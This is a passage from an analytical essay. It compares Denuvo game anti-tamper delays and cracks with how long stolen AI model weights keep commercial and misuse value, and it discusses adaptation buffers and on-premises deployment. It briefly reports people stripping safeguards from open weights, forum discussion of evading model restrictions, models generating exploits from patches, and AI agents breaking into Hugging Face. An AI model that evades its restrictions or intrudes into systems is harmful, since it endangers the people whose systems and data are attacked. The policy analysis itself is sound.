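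A crack is better for the pirate than a bypass because it avoids the bypass's security, speed and reliability problems. Early bypasses required users to switch off Windows features that protect against ransomware and other malware, and to install a hypervisor with complete control over the computer. An administrator of the forum where much of the development took place warned that a serious flaw in the hypervisor could give an attacker undetectable access, even if its makers were honest. The bypasses also ran slowly or unreliably on many computers with Intel processors. Sobiraj (2026) reports in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich* that Voices38 advertised his cracks as "old school proper releases" that would free players from their "hypervisor prison".

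Cracks also came faster than in the quiet years before. In early March, voices38 announced that his tools for the 2024 version of Denuvo were ready and that he would work on the 2025 version next, according to GSMinfo's *Куди зник voices38, найвідоміший зламувач Denuvo*. Tools for one version help with every game that uses it, which could explain how he cracked *Lego Batman* on its release day in May and released five older games together in September. However, Sobiraj thinks that most of the work is manual and that a program to crack games automatically is unrealistic.

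### Whether a risky bypass costs as many sales

The earlier formula for lost revenue assumed that displacement stays the same once a pirated copy exists. If fewer people use a bypass than would use a crack, the calculation needs two rates. Let b be the displacement while only a bypass is available, and d the displacement once there is a crack. If the bypass arrives at time t₁ and the crack at t₂, then:

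loss = b × (S(t₁) − S(t₂)) + d × S(t₂)

A game whose remaining revenue halves every three weeks earns three quarters of its lifetime revenue in the first six weeks. Suppose a bypass appears on release day and a crack six weeks later, and the crack displaces 20 percent of sales from then on. If the bypass also displaces 20 percent of sales until the crack appears, the publisher loses 20 percent of lifetime revenue. If the bypass displaces only 5 percent, the loss is just under 9 percent, and if it displaces none, the loss is 5 percent. How much the class break cost publishers therefore depends mainly on the share of sales the bypass displaces, which nobody seems to have measured.

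Some players refused to use the bypass. VGC reports that people were uncomfortable giving a hacker's software such deep access and kept downloading cracks instead. DSOGaming's writer repeatedly called switching off security features "a no-no". Many of those who do accept the risk may also have little money to spend on games, so they would have bought few anyway. Both effects would make b smaller than d.

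The gap probably narrowed during the year. FitGirl at first refused to distribute games with a bypass, writing that no game was worth the possible damage to a computer. After the bypass developers removed the most drastic requirements, FitGirl began distributing these games, clearly labeled, and promised to replace the bypasses with cracks when possible. Other popular distributors did the same. TorrentFreak had found no reports of major security incidents linked to the bypasses by then, but it doubted that the average pirate would read the warnings.

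*Phantom Blade Zero* had sold more than four million copies and had over 200,000 daily players in November, according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*. The sales figure includes console sales, which the crack didn't affect, and doesn't show how many copies the game would have sold on PC without a crack. Volckmann's data end before the hypervisor bypasses, so they don't measure the bypasses' effect.

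His method could still help to estimate b. *Requiem* had been available through a bypass for more than a month when voices38 cracked it. If its sales then fell faster than sales of games of the same age that had only a bypass, the crack must have displaced some sales that the bypass hadn't. If they didn't, either the bypass had already displaced about as many sales as a crack would, or neither displaced many. The comparison would need far more than one game, and the biggest releases of 2026 probably differed too much in popularity to give a clear answer.

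Publishers' decisions are weak evidence too. According to Sobiraj, publishers removed Denuvo from three games shortly before another group, RUNE, released pirated copies: *007 First Light*, *Dragon Quest VII Reimagined* and *Dragon's Dogma 2*. The last of these switched to a different product. Publishers had for years been removing Denuvo after the launch window, so these removals may have had little to do with the bypass. Ubisoft kept Denuvo in *Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced* and *Avatar: Frontiers of Pandora* even after pirates had broken the protection in both, according to DSOGaming.

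*Star Wars: Galactic Racer* came out in October with a new version of Denuvo, although its publisher, Secret Mode, had seemed to lose confidence in the software before the release. Secret Mode had removed every mention of Denuvo from the game's Steam page, and Overclock3D's *Denuvo Removed from Star Wars Galactic Racer ahead of launch* linked this to the reports that Denuvo had failed everywhere.

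### Irdeto's technical response

Irdeto told TorrentFreak in the spring that it was working on updated protection. Its spokesman Daniel Butschek said the changes would not slow games down and that Denuvo would not need to run at a level below Windows. According to Tom's Hardware, Kirigiri, who had released some of the bypasses, thought Denuvo would never be able to detect the method properly from its current level. TorrentFreak suggested that Denuvo could look for indirect signs of an unfamiliar hypervisor, such as slower responses from the processor.

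Such detection would have to be accurate. Windows itself often runs on top of a Microsoft hypervisor, so Denuvo can't block a game whenever it detects one. A test that confused Microsoft's hypervisor with a pirate's would lock out people who had paid for the game, and a more cautious test would miss some of the bypasses.

Updates also can't affect copies that pirates already have, so they are most useful for games that haven't come out yet. DonanımHaber's *Korsan oyunlara darbe* reports a claim that the new technology had made about 60 games uncrackable, but that can't be true of copies already in circulation, and Irdeto had not officially commented on it.

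The other reported measure was a regular online check. According to HotHardware, an X account called Pirat_Nation said the publisher 2K and Denuvo might require some games to contact a server every 14 days. Licences, real or faked, would then no longer last indefinitely, and paying customers couldn't play offline for longer than two weeks. FitGirl thought pirates might get around even a daily check.

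*Galactic Racer* was an early test of the new version, and the usual bypass didn't work on it at first. An improved one appeared at the end of October, and there were reports of a crack in November, according to GSMinfo's *Microsoft разрабатывает новую систему защиты для Windows 11*. The game went on sale on 6 October, so the protection lasted a little over three weeks. For the fast seller in the earlier table, a delay that long would prevent a loss of at least 10 percent of lifetime revenue if the bypass displaced as many sales as a crack. *Phantom Blade Zero* also took voices38 some weeks to crack, though it isn't clear whether a bypass appeared sooner.

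Denuvo had therefore delayed the crack of at least one new release again, but by weeks, whereas many games between 2020 and 2025 stayed uncracked for years. Irdeto might count three weeks as a success, since it calls the first 14 days critical. But the improved bypass may work on other games with the same version of Denuvo, and if it does, the next release will be cracked much sooner.

Microsoft may help Denuvo without intending to. On 17 November it announced Windows Baseline Protection, which combines eight existing security mechanisms into a single check. A program can query Windows for the result and exit if the computer fails. The bypasses usually require users to turn off some of these mechanisms, so a game could use the check to block those users.

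Microsoft plans to release the feature in 2027, and Denuvo has not said it will use it. The feature would help only if a bypass couldn't also fake the response from Windows. A publisher that required it would turn away honest customers whose computers fail the check, perhaps because the machines are old or set up unusually.

### The lawsuit and the end of DenuvOwO

Irdeto also took legal action against the people behind the releases. Denuvo sued voices38 on 14 September, seeking damages and an order against circumventing its protection in any "past, present, or future video game". It listed a Discord identifier, a Reddit account and seven Steam accounts that it believes belong to him. According to GSMinfo, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam, refused to hand over data without a court order. *Denuvo gegen Voices38* (Frank, 2026) reports that in October the court approved a revised set of nine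 requests for data instead of the original 46.

The lawsuit may have had more effect on people it didn't name. On 27 September, reports spread that DenuvOwO had disbanded because of it, and Sobiraj writes that a member confirmed the breakup. A popular forum also removed links to the group's releases and blocked some users, apparently to reduce its legal risk. Voices38 released nothing for more than a month but was releasing cracks again by 21 October. He never explained the pause, which may have been unrelated to the lawsuit.

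Denuvo had stopped a cracker this way before. In 2018, Bulgarian police seized Voksi's computers after the company filed a complaint, and he said he could no longer continue, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo takes legal action against cracker Voksi*. That worked because Voksi was identifiable and much of his skill was hard to replace. DenuvOwO's method is easier to pass on. A forum user quoted by Sobiraj suspected that the group's releases included the bypass's source code, which would let someone else continue developing it. The improved bypass for *Galactic Racer* appeared about a month after the group's end, so someone could still develop the method.

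The legal action also makes Irdeto's new software harder to judge. *Galactic Racer* came out nine days after the news that DenuvOwO had disbanded, while voices38 was inactive. Nobody can tell how much of the three-week delay came from better protection and how much from the absence of the people who had done most of the earlier work.

### Copies released without protection

A publisher can also lose the whole delay through its own mistake. In 2019, Bethesda sold an unprotected version of *Rage 2* in its own shop, and two days later it removed Denuvo from the Steam version. Similar mistakes exposed an unprotected program file for *Devil May Cry 5* and an unencrypted early download of *Final Fantasy XV*.

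Each mistake exposed only one game and didn't help pirates crack the next, so these were not class breaks. But a game is protected only as long as its weakest copy is, and every additional shop, demo, early download or review copy is another chance for a mistake. If a publisher prepares five versions and each has a 3 percent chance of going out unprotected, the chance that at least one does is about 14 percent. Publishers could reduce that risk at little cost by checking every version before release, but not by using better anti-tamper software.

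## Whether stolen model weights lose their value with time

A crack does less damage to a game's publisher the later it comes. The same may not be true of stolen model weights, because whoever has them can go on using and copying the model for years.

How fast a stolen model loses value depends on which kind of value is meant. Its commercial value is the money it can earn or save for whoever has it, largely at the developer's expense. Its misuse value is how much it helps someone who wants to do harm. Its marginal misuse value is how much more it helps that person than the best freely available model does.

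Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker succeeds at a harmful task in 5 percent of attempts without AI, in 20 percent with the best free model and in 50 percent with a stolen one. The stolen model's misuse value is then 45 percentage points, and its marginal misuse value is 30. Half a year later, another company publishes a model that also raises the success rate to 50 percent. The marginal misuse value falls to zero, but the stolen model still helps the attacker as much as before. The distinction between the two measures matters a great deal for what a delay can achieve.

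### Commercial value

A stolen model is worth most to a competitor while nothing better or cheaper is on sale, and that period is short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one capability index and tracks which model leads it. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so some of these models still had no clear superior when they lost the lead.

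Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, reduce the value of a stolen copy more directly, because nobody needs to steal a model when an equally good one is free. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model had yet been significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open model has to score higher than the closed one it is catching up with. The true gap may be longer, since open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions aren't public, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

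The price of reaching a given benchmark score also falls quickly. Epoch estimated in 2025 that it fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, which means it halved about every four months at the slowest and about every five weeks at the fastest. One of the two invented games in the earlier comparison lost half its remaining revenue every three weeks and the other every twelve, so in this respect a model resembles a game whose sales decline fairly slowly.

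*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the cost of two models on security tasks that both always solved. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released four months later, cost $6.12.

Stolen weights are also losing value in the market for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualized revenue. A thief who offered a stolen copy of an older Claude model for such work would now compete with free alternatives.

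Some commercial value probably lasts longer. A rival could study stolen weights to improve its own models, and customers who have built systems around a model may keep paying for it after better ones appear. Still, a developer that worries only about lost revenue is much like a game publisher, and a delay of some months would protect much of what it could lose.

### Marginal misuse value

Stolen weights add less to what an attacker could do with open-weight models as those models catch up on the particular ability the attacker wants to misuse. They may catch up on that ability earlier or later than they do in general. Cyber attacks are the best-measured case.

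AISI compared models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long, multi-step attack. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and they lack the active defenders a real attacker would face.

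Other researchers get similar figures. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It puts GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind the leading closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber ability.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight lag |
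|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | general capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | cyber, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | cyber, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | cyber, GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

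Because the methods differ, the table can't show whether the lag in cyber ability is still shrinking. AISI found that the lag narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but warned that this result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at developing attacks.

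The gap can also be longer. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models in general have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023. A developer that counts on a four-month lag could be wrong by as much as ten months.

If the recent figures hold, a stolen model gives an attacker an advantage over freely available models for about four to seven months. Protection that lasts that long would prevent nearly all of the additional misuse that the theft would allow, so delay may seem a good strategy for weights as well.

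#### Why a shrinking margin is little comfort

A stolen model's advantage over free models shrinks only because someone else has released the same ability. If attackers can break into hospitals with a stolen model today and with a free one in six months, the hospitals are no safer in six months. The developer can reasonably say by then that its stolen copy adds little to the danger, but this affects only the developer's share of the blame.

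In a game, by contrast, the decline in value is real, because a crack can't take back what the publisher has already earned.

The margin also depends on what other companies and governments decide. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company acknowledged that it can't control how people modify or use the weights once they are public, and the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. If regulation kept dangerous abilities out of open-weight models, attackers would have less to work with, and a stolen closed model would keep its advantage for longer. A policy that reduces misuse overall can therefore make theft more damaging and require protection to last longer.

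A published or stolen model is also hard to take out of circulation. AISI calls the risk from releasing dangerous open weights persistent and irreversible, because people can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. The hardware needed to run a model of a given capability also gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card had matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

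#### Old weights can become more useful

A game's remaining revenue can only fall, but a model can become more useful for misuse after it is stolen. Developers usually train a base model on a huge amount of text, then give it further training, called post-training, to make it good at particular kinds of work. Someone with the weights can repeat the post-training with better methods.

Z.ai's own models show how much post-training can add. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement comes from post-training. According to the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, it more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks of exploitation, the step in which an attacker turns a software flaw into a working attack. Z.ai writes there that the cyber ability developed faster than it had expected. These are the company's own figures, and a thief would probably have less skill and computing power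 than Z.ai, though a more capable attacker can also obtain the thief's copy.

Even without retraining, a model can do more if its user lets it work longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports this effect for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. When the model could process up to ten million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) on tasks it had failed before, the tasks it could complete half the time went from those that take an expert 3.1 hours to those that take 10.5. As computing gets cheaper, the owner of an old copy can afford more of these long attempts.

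A developer should be careful about judging the damage from a theft by what the model could do on the day it leaked. The stolen weights may become more dangerous for a year or two before better defences or newer models make them unimportant.

### How long different kinds of misuse last

Stolen model weights permanently lose value for misuse only when the targets become harder to harm. The speed of that change differs so much between cyber attacks, biology and deception that a single rate of decline for all misuse would be meaningless.

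#### Cyber attacks

Defenders can remove some of a stolen model's value by repairing the software flaws it would be used to exploit. Someone has to find each flaw, write a fix and install it on every affected machine, and the last step is often slow. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that in 2017 the WannaCry malware struck 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used.

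A published fix also helps attackers for a while. By comparing the program before and after the change, they can see where the flaw was and attack machines that haven't yet received the update. This used to take scarce experts weeks. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much AI speeds it up. They gave the AI model Mythos Preview 18 recent fixes for the Firefox browser, and it produced eight working attacks in roughly 12 hours. The median wait between a fix becoming public and its release to Firefox users was 19 days.

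The tests used one part of the browser rather than a whole computer, and a real attacker must also find victims and avoid detection. Still, an open-weight model soon followed the closed one. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done something similar for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

Mozilla normally keeps detailed Firefox bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update late, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). This is also a delay strategy, on a small scale, and it works less well if a model can reconstruct the flaw from the fix.

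The outlook for defenders is better over a longer period. A stolen model improves only as far as the people holding it can improve it, while software companies can check their code with newer and stronger models before releasing it. In a few years, the old model may be unable to find the flaws left in well-maintained software. But it could still find flaws in medical devices and industrial control systems, which may run for years without an update. The model's value in cyber attacks would then fall substantially but level off well above zero, and most of the remaining harm would be to organisations that can't easily update their systems.

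#### Biology

Knowledge of how to make a pathogen doesn't go out of date the way a browser flaw does once people install the update. A stolen model that could really help someone make one would stay dangerous until there were countermeasures, such as reliable screening of synthetic DNA orders, earlier detection of outbreaks, or vaccines. Some of these take years to develop and have to work in many countries. Nobody else can notice suspicious requests when the model runs on the attacker's own hardware, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out.

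It is less clear how much current models would help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform experts with doctorates on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, but a correct answer doesn't by itself enable an untrained person to carry out an experiment.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models, with the developers' safety filters switched off. In the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

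The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent), so the models gave no measurable advantage. Cell culture had the highest success rate of the three tasks. On it, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants with language models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish it.

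Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that the models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a small disadvantage to more than a doubling. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than a written description.

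The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn any novice into a competent virologist, but it can't rule out a meaningful effect. Far fewer people finished the core sequence than the researchers had planned for, so if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Participants got just four hours of training in using language models, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues say the result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, particularly for models with specialised tools built around them.

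The trial also did not include people who already had laboratory skills, who may be better able to recognise a wrong answer. Models have also improved since the summer of 2025. The trial suggests that the misuse value of a model from that time was probably modest for novices. It did not measure how fast that value declines, and there is little reason to expect a quick decline. A later model that gave more help would continue to give it until countermeasures were in place.

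#### Fraud and persuasion

Whether people will adapt to fraud and manipulation by AI is much harder to predict. Banks can add checks before large transfers, and families can agree on a password for emergency calls. But people can't be updated like computers, and a fraudster can change the story once potential victims start to recognise it.

Old weights may also hold their value better when used for persuasion, which depends less on having the newest model. AISI tested how persuasive chatbots are in experiments with nearly 77,000 participants in the UK, published in *Science* in December 2025. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and changing the instructions given to the model raised it by up to 27 percent. Both mattered more than making the model larger. The experiments measured changes in stated political opinions after a conversation, which may be weak evidence of how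 people vote or who falls for a scam.

Some manipulation has a deadline. Weights that leak the day after a vote are too late to be used in that election, so a short delay can be as valuable as it is for a game. But the leaked model will still be available for the next election.

### What a three-month delay saves

The calculation used for a game's revenue also works for the harm a stolen model might cause. The table shows how much of the possible loss is left after protection has held for three months, or 13 weeks. All three rates of decline are illustrative.

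| How the possible loss per week changes | Share of the total still to be lost after three months | Delay needed to get down to 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| halves every three weeks | 5% | 3 months |
| halves every year | 84% | 4.3 years |
| stays constant for ten years, then ends | 97.5% | 9.5 years |

For the fast-selling game in the first row, three months of protection prevents 95 percent of the loss that a leak on the first day could have caused. If the possible loss halves every year, as it might for attacks on software that companies slowly repair, the same protection prevents only 16 percent. If the possible loss stays constant for ten years, which is closer to the situation in biology without new countermeasures, it prevents 2.5 percent.

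The commercial value of a model lies somewhere between the first two rows. If that value fell as fast as prices have, between 18 and 58 percent of it would be left after three months. A developer concerned only with revenue and a government concerned about biological weapons could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same protection is any good.

Preventing a small percentage of a large loss can be worth more than preventing most of a small one. If a €5 million game would lose €1 million to piracy, preventing 95 percent of that loss would be worth €950,000. If the expected harm from a stolen model were €10 billion spread evenly over ten years, a three-month delay would prevent 2.5 percent of it, which would be worth €250 million. The delay could easily be worth paying for, but it would leave nearly all of the harm in place, so a delay that is long enough for a game would not make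 the model safe.

The table also assumes that the decline follows the same schedule whether or not anyone has stolen the model. This is roughly true of a game, because people lose interest in it anyway. But for most kinds of misuse, the harm declines only if somebody works to reduce it.

### Using the delay to prepare

The main argument for delay in AI is that it gives society time to prepare. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made this case in 2025 with the idea of "adaptation buffers", the time between when an AI capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible (*Helen Toner*, an episode of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution).

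In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues against trying to stop the most capable models from spreading at all, much as governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Some people in AI safety think this is necessary because there are enough terrorists and other dangerous people in the world. Toner calls her alternative more realistic and less authoritarian. An essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute supports her claim that it is more realistic. The essay argues that nuclear controls have been at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is physically hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and computer files are easy to copy.

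Toner's buffer lasts until an ability spreads in the ordinary way, but a theft ends it early. Suppose open-weight models would match a new closed model after six months. Defenders lose five months of preparation if the weights leak after one month, but only one month if they leak after five. Under this strategy, protection therefore only needs to last until the ability would have become available anyway. Based on the lags in the table above, that is roughly four to seven months for cyber attacks.

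In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had earlier described what this preparation might involve. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability that has spread to a given extent. Society can try to prevent a harmful use, defend against it as it happens, or repair the damage afterwards. With a cyber attack, for example, companies could fix flaws in their software, watch their networks for intruders and restore their systems from backups. They recommend adaptation alongside controls on AI systems, partly because these controls become less practical as more developers can build advanced models.

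#### When defenders start

How much a delay helps depends heavily on whether defenders use it to prepare. For example, an attack might cause ten units of harm a month for the six months defenders need to prepare, and one unit a month afterwards. If the weights leaked immediately, the harm over three years would total 90 units.

Suppose the weights stay secret for three months. If defenders start work when the model first appears, the attacker has three months before the defenders are ready, and total harm falls to 60. If they wait until the attacks begin, the attacker still has the full six months, and total harm falls only to 87. The same protection prevents a third of the harm in the first case and about 3 percent in the second. These numbers are invented too, but the difference doesn't depend on their exact size.

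Vendors of copy protection don't have this problem, because a publisher earns money during the delay just by having the game on sale. Nobody needs to persuade thousands of other organisations to act.

#### Early access in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak gave selected organisations access to powerful models so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

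Firefox is the best-documented example. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in February, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. The fixes reached hundreds of millions of users in the next version. After Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April, roughly as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

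This is strong evidence that a capable defender can use a buffer, but weaker evidence that Firefox is now safe, because nobody knows how many flaws remain or whether attackers would have found the same ones. Mozilla is also unusually well placed as a defender because it has security engineers, controls its own code and can update most of its users automatically.

Z.ai gave defenders much less time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks and then published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Two weeks may be enough to find flaws in an important program, but it is rarely enough to write, test and distribute the fixes. The 19-day median for Firefox, which Xiao and colleagues call fast by industry standards, is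 longer than that.

#### Objections

Critics doubt that defenders can move fast enough. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, argued in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) offers some evidence of attackers' speed. Nine days after GLM-5.2 was released, it quoted a security consultant who said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the model's restrictions. This suggests that the buffer ends almost as soon as the weights are public, although the discussions don't show that any attack succeeded.

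The blogger jyn thinks that Glasswing and Daybreak did a lot of good but didn't give defenders enough time. In jyn's view, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash already lets almost anyone with some savings run attacks day and night with hardly any human involvement. This claim goes further than the published tests, in which open-weight models still trailed closed ones on the hardest attacks. But the worry about timing is reasonable, because many organisations take longer to replace an old system than the lag of four to seven months.

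Restricting a model to selected defenders leaves everyone else without it. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, guardrails blocked leading American models from helping with the investigation, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead, as Axios reports. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, sees this as an argument for openness, because a defence that stops one attack can protect many others. Papadatos calls that overstated. The case shows that open weights can help a skilled company under attack, but it is little evidence that they would help a hospital without a security team.

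A reader of Toner's post asked why society shouldn't slow AI development instead of hurrying to adapt to it. Slower development would lengthen the buffer only if open-weight developers slowed down too, because otherwise they would catch up with the closed developers. But society could do both, and anyone who doubts that hospitals can adapt in six months has good reason to want both.

### The military precedent

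The US military has used delay for more than two decades to protect weapons technology rather than sales. An adversary could study the technology in American weapons if it secretly bought an exported system or recovered one from a battlefield. The Department of Defense therefore requires anti-tamper protection for critical technology. Its 2015 directive describes this as engineering meant to prevent or delay an adversary's exploitation of that technology, for example to copy it or develop countermeasures.

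The military, like a game publisher, has to assume that its opponent has the equipment and can take it apart. But the advantage the military protects can last for decades, and its opponent may be a government with far more money and patience than a group of crackers.

Suppose an adversary would need two years to understand a captured radar and build a device to jam it, and protection adds another three. If the United States can replace the radar within four years, the delay preserves its advantage for the old radar's whole useful life. Without a replacement, the protection only postpones the countermeasure by three years. The protection is therefore valuable as part of a plan to have a replacement ready in time.

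That plan has been hard to carry out. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that managers of weapons programmes struggled to decide which technologies were critical. Adding the protection late in a weapon's development could also raise costs and cause delays. An AI developer would similarly struggle to decide which models to protect, since a model's most dangerous ability may emerge only after someone trains it further.

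Releasing a new AI model doesn't limit what criminals can do with a stolen older one, whereas a new radar restores the military's advantage. The closest equivalent to a new radar is a better defence against misuse, such as repaired software or a system for screening DNA orders. The Pentagon orders its own replacements, but an AI developer has to rely on software companies, hospitals and governments to build most of these defences before the protection on its model's weights fails.

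## How long weights could be kept secret on a customer's hardware

A developer can protect its weights most simply by never handing them over. Most closed models run in data centres that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send requests over the internet. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it gives outsiders access to its most capable models only in this way, so that the weights "remain controlled".

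Some customers can't use a model that runs on the developer's servers. A bank may have to keep its records in its own building, and a weapons laboratory can't send classified data to an outside company. If the developer installs the model on the customer's premises instead, it has to protect the weights on hardware the customer controls, as a game publisher has to protect a game on a player's computer.

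### Closed models on customers' premises

Google has sold such installations since 2025. Shirodkar's *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (2025) announced that Gemini models would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud software for customers' own buildings. One version is air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network, and the US government had authorised it for Secret and Top Secret work. Gemini became generally available on that version on 27 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model customers could run on-premises.

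A day later, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer the laboratory had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers from three American nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine. Los Alamos did not describe any technical protection for the weights. They are presumably protected mainly by the same guards, security clearances and isolated network as everything else on the machine.

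The air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud runs on hardware that Google supplies, while customers of the connected version use their own, according to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026). For the connected version, Google Cloud's *How it works* specifies a Dell server with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors, or GPUs, and a Google technician has to visit to install the software. The customer buys and maintains the machine, and Google manages the software.

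The machine also has to stay in contact with Google. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the part of the system that runs the model shuts down until contact resumes. The air-gapped version can't have such a check.

In April 2026, the cloud company Cirrascale began offering an air-gapped Gemini server that Google doesn't own. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the server, it shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to send it back. To update the model, the customer either briefly connects the server to Google over a private line or swaps it for a new one.

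These are a seller's claims, and Driggers didn't explain how a disconnected server gets the model back after a power cut. Either the server keeps an encrypted copy on its disks, or someone has to come and load the model again.

A developer can also limit its losses by installing a weaker model, since a thief would gain little from one that free models have already overtaken. Google's documentation for the connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from 2025, although Sambi announced a preview of newer Flash models in April 2026. However, customers want the best model available, and Driggers advertised his server as "full blown Gemini".

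OpenAI was more cautious with the US military in 2026. According to its *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the military can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, not on equipment in the field. OpenAI said it did this so it could better enforce its limits on how the military uses the models. The arrangement also keeps the weights out of reach of anyone who captures a vehicle or a field computer.

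### Why weights are harder to protect than a game

A pirate who copies a game also copies the protection in its code and still has to disable it. Weights are only numbers, and any program that performs the right calculations can use them. A thief who gets an unencrypted copy can therefore run the model without the developer's software, which contains the checks and contacts the developer's servers. The thief still needs to know the model's structure, such as how many layers it has and how they connect, but the sizes of the tables of numbers reveal much of this structure.

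About a week after the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the model on an ordinary laptop. The weights had no protection for him to remove.

A developer could encrypt the weights and have its software decrypt them with a value tied to the customer's hardware, much as Denuvo ties a game to the buyer's computer. But the decrypted weights would have to be in memory whenever the model ran. A game can decrypt a small piece of code, use it and hide it again, whereas a large model needs most or all of its weights repeatedly for every answer. Decrypting them piece by piece in ordinary software would be very slow, and a thief could still collect the pieces over time.

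| | Protected game | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | a program that runs without its checks | one unencrypted copy of the numbers |
| After a successful attack | each new version may need a new crack | the copy works in any compatible software |
| Who has the protected files | every buyer | a limited number of customers |
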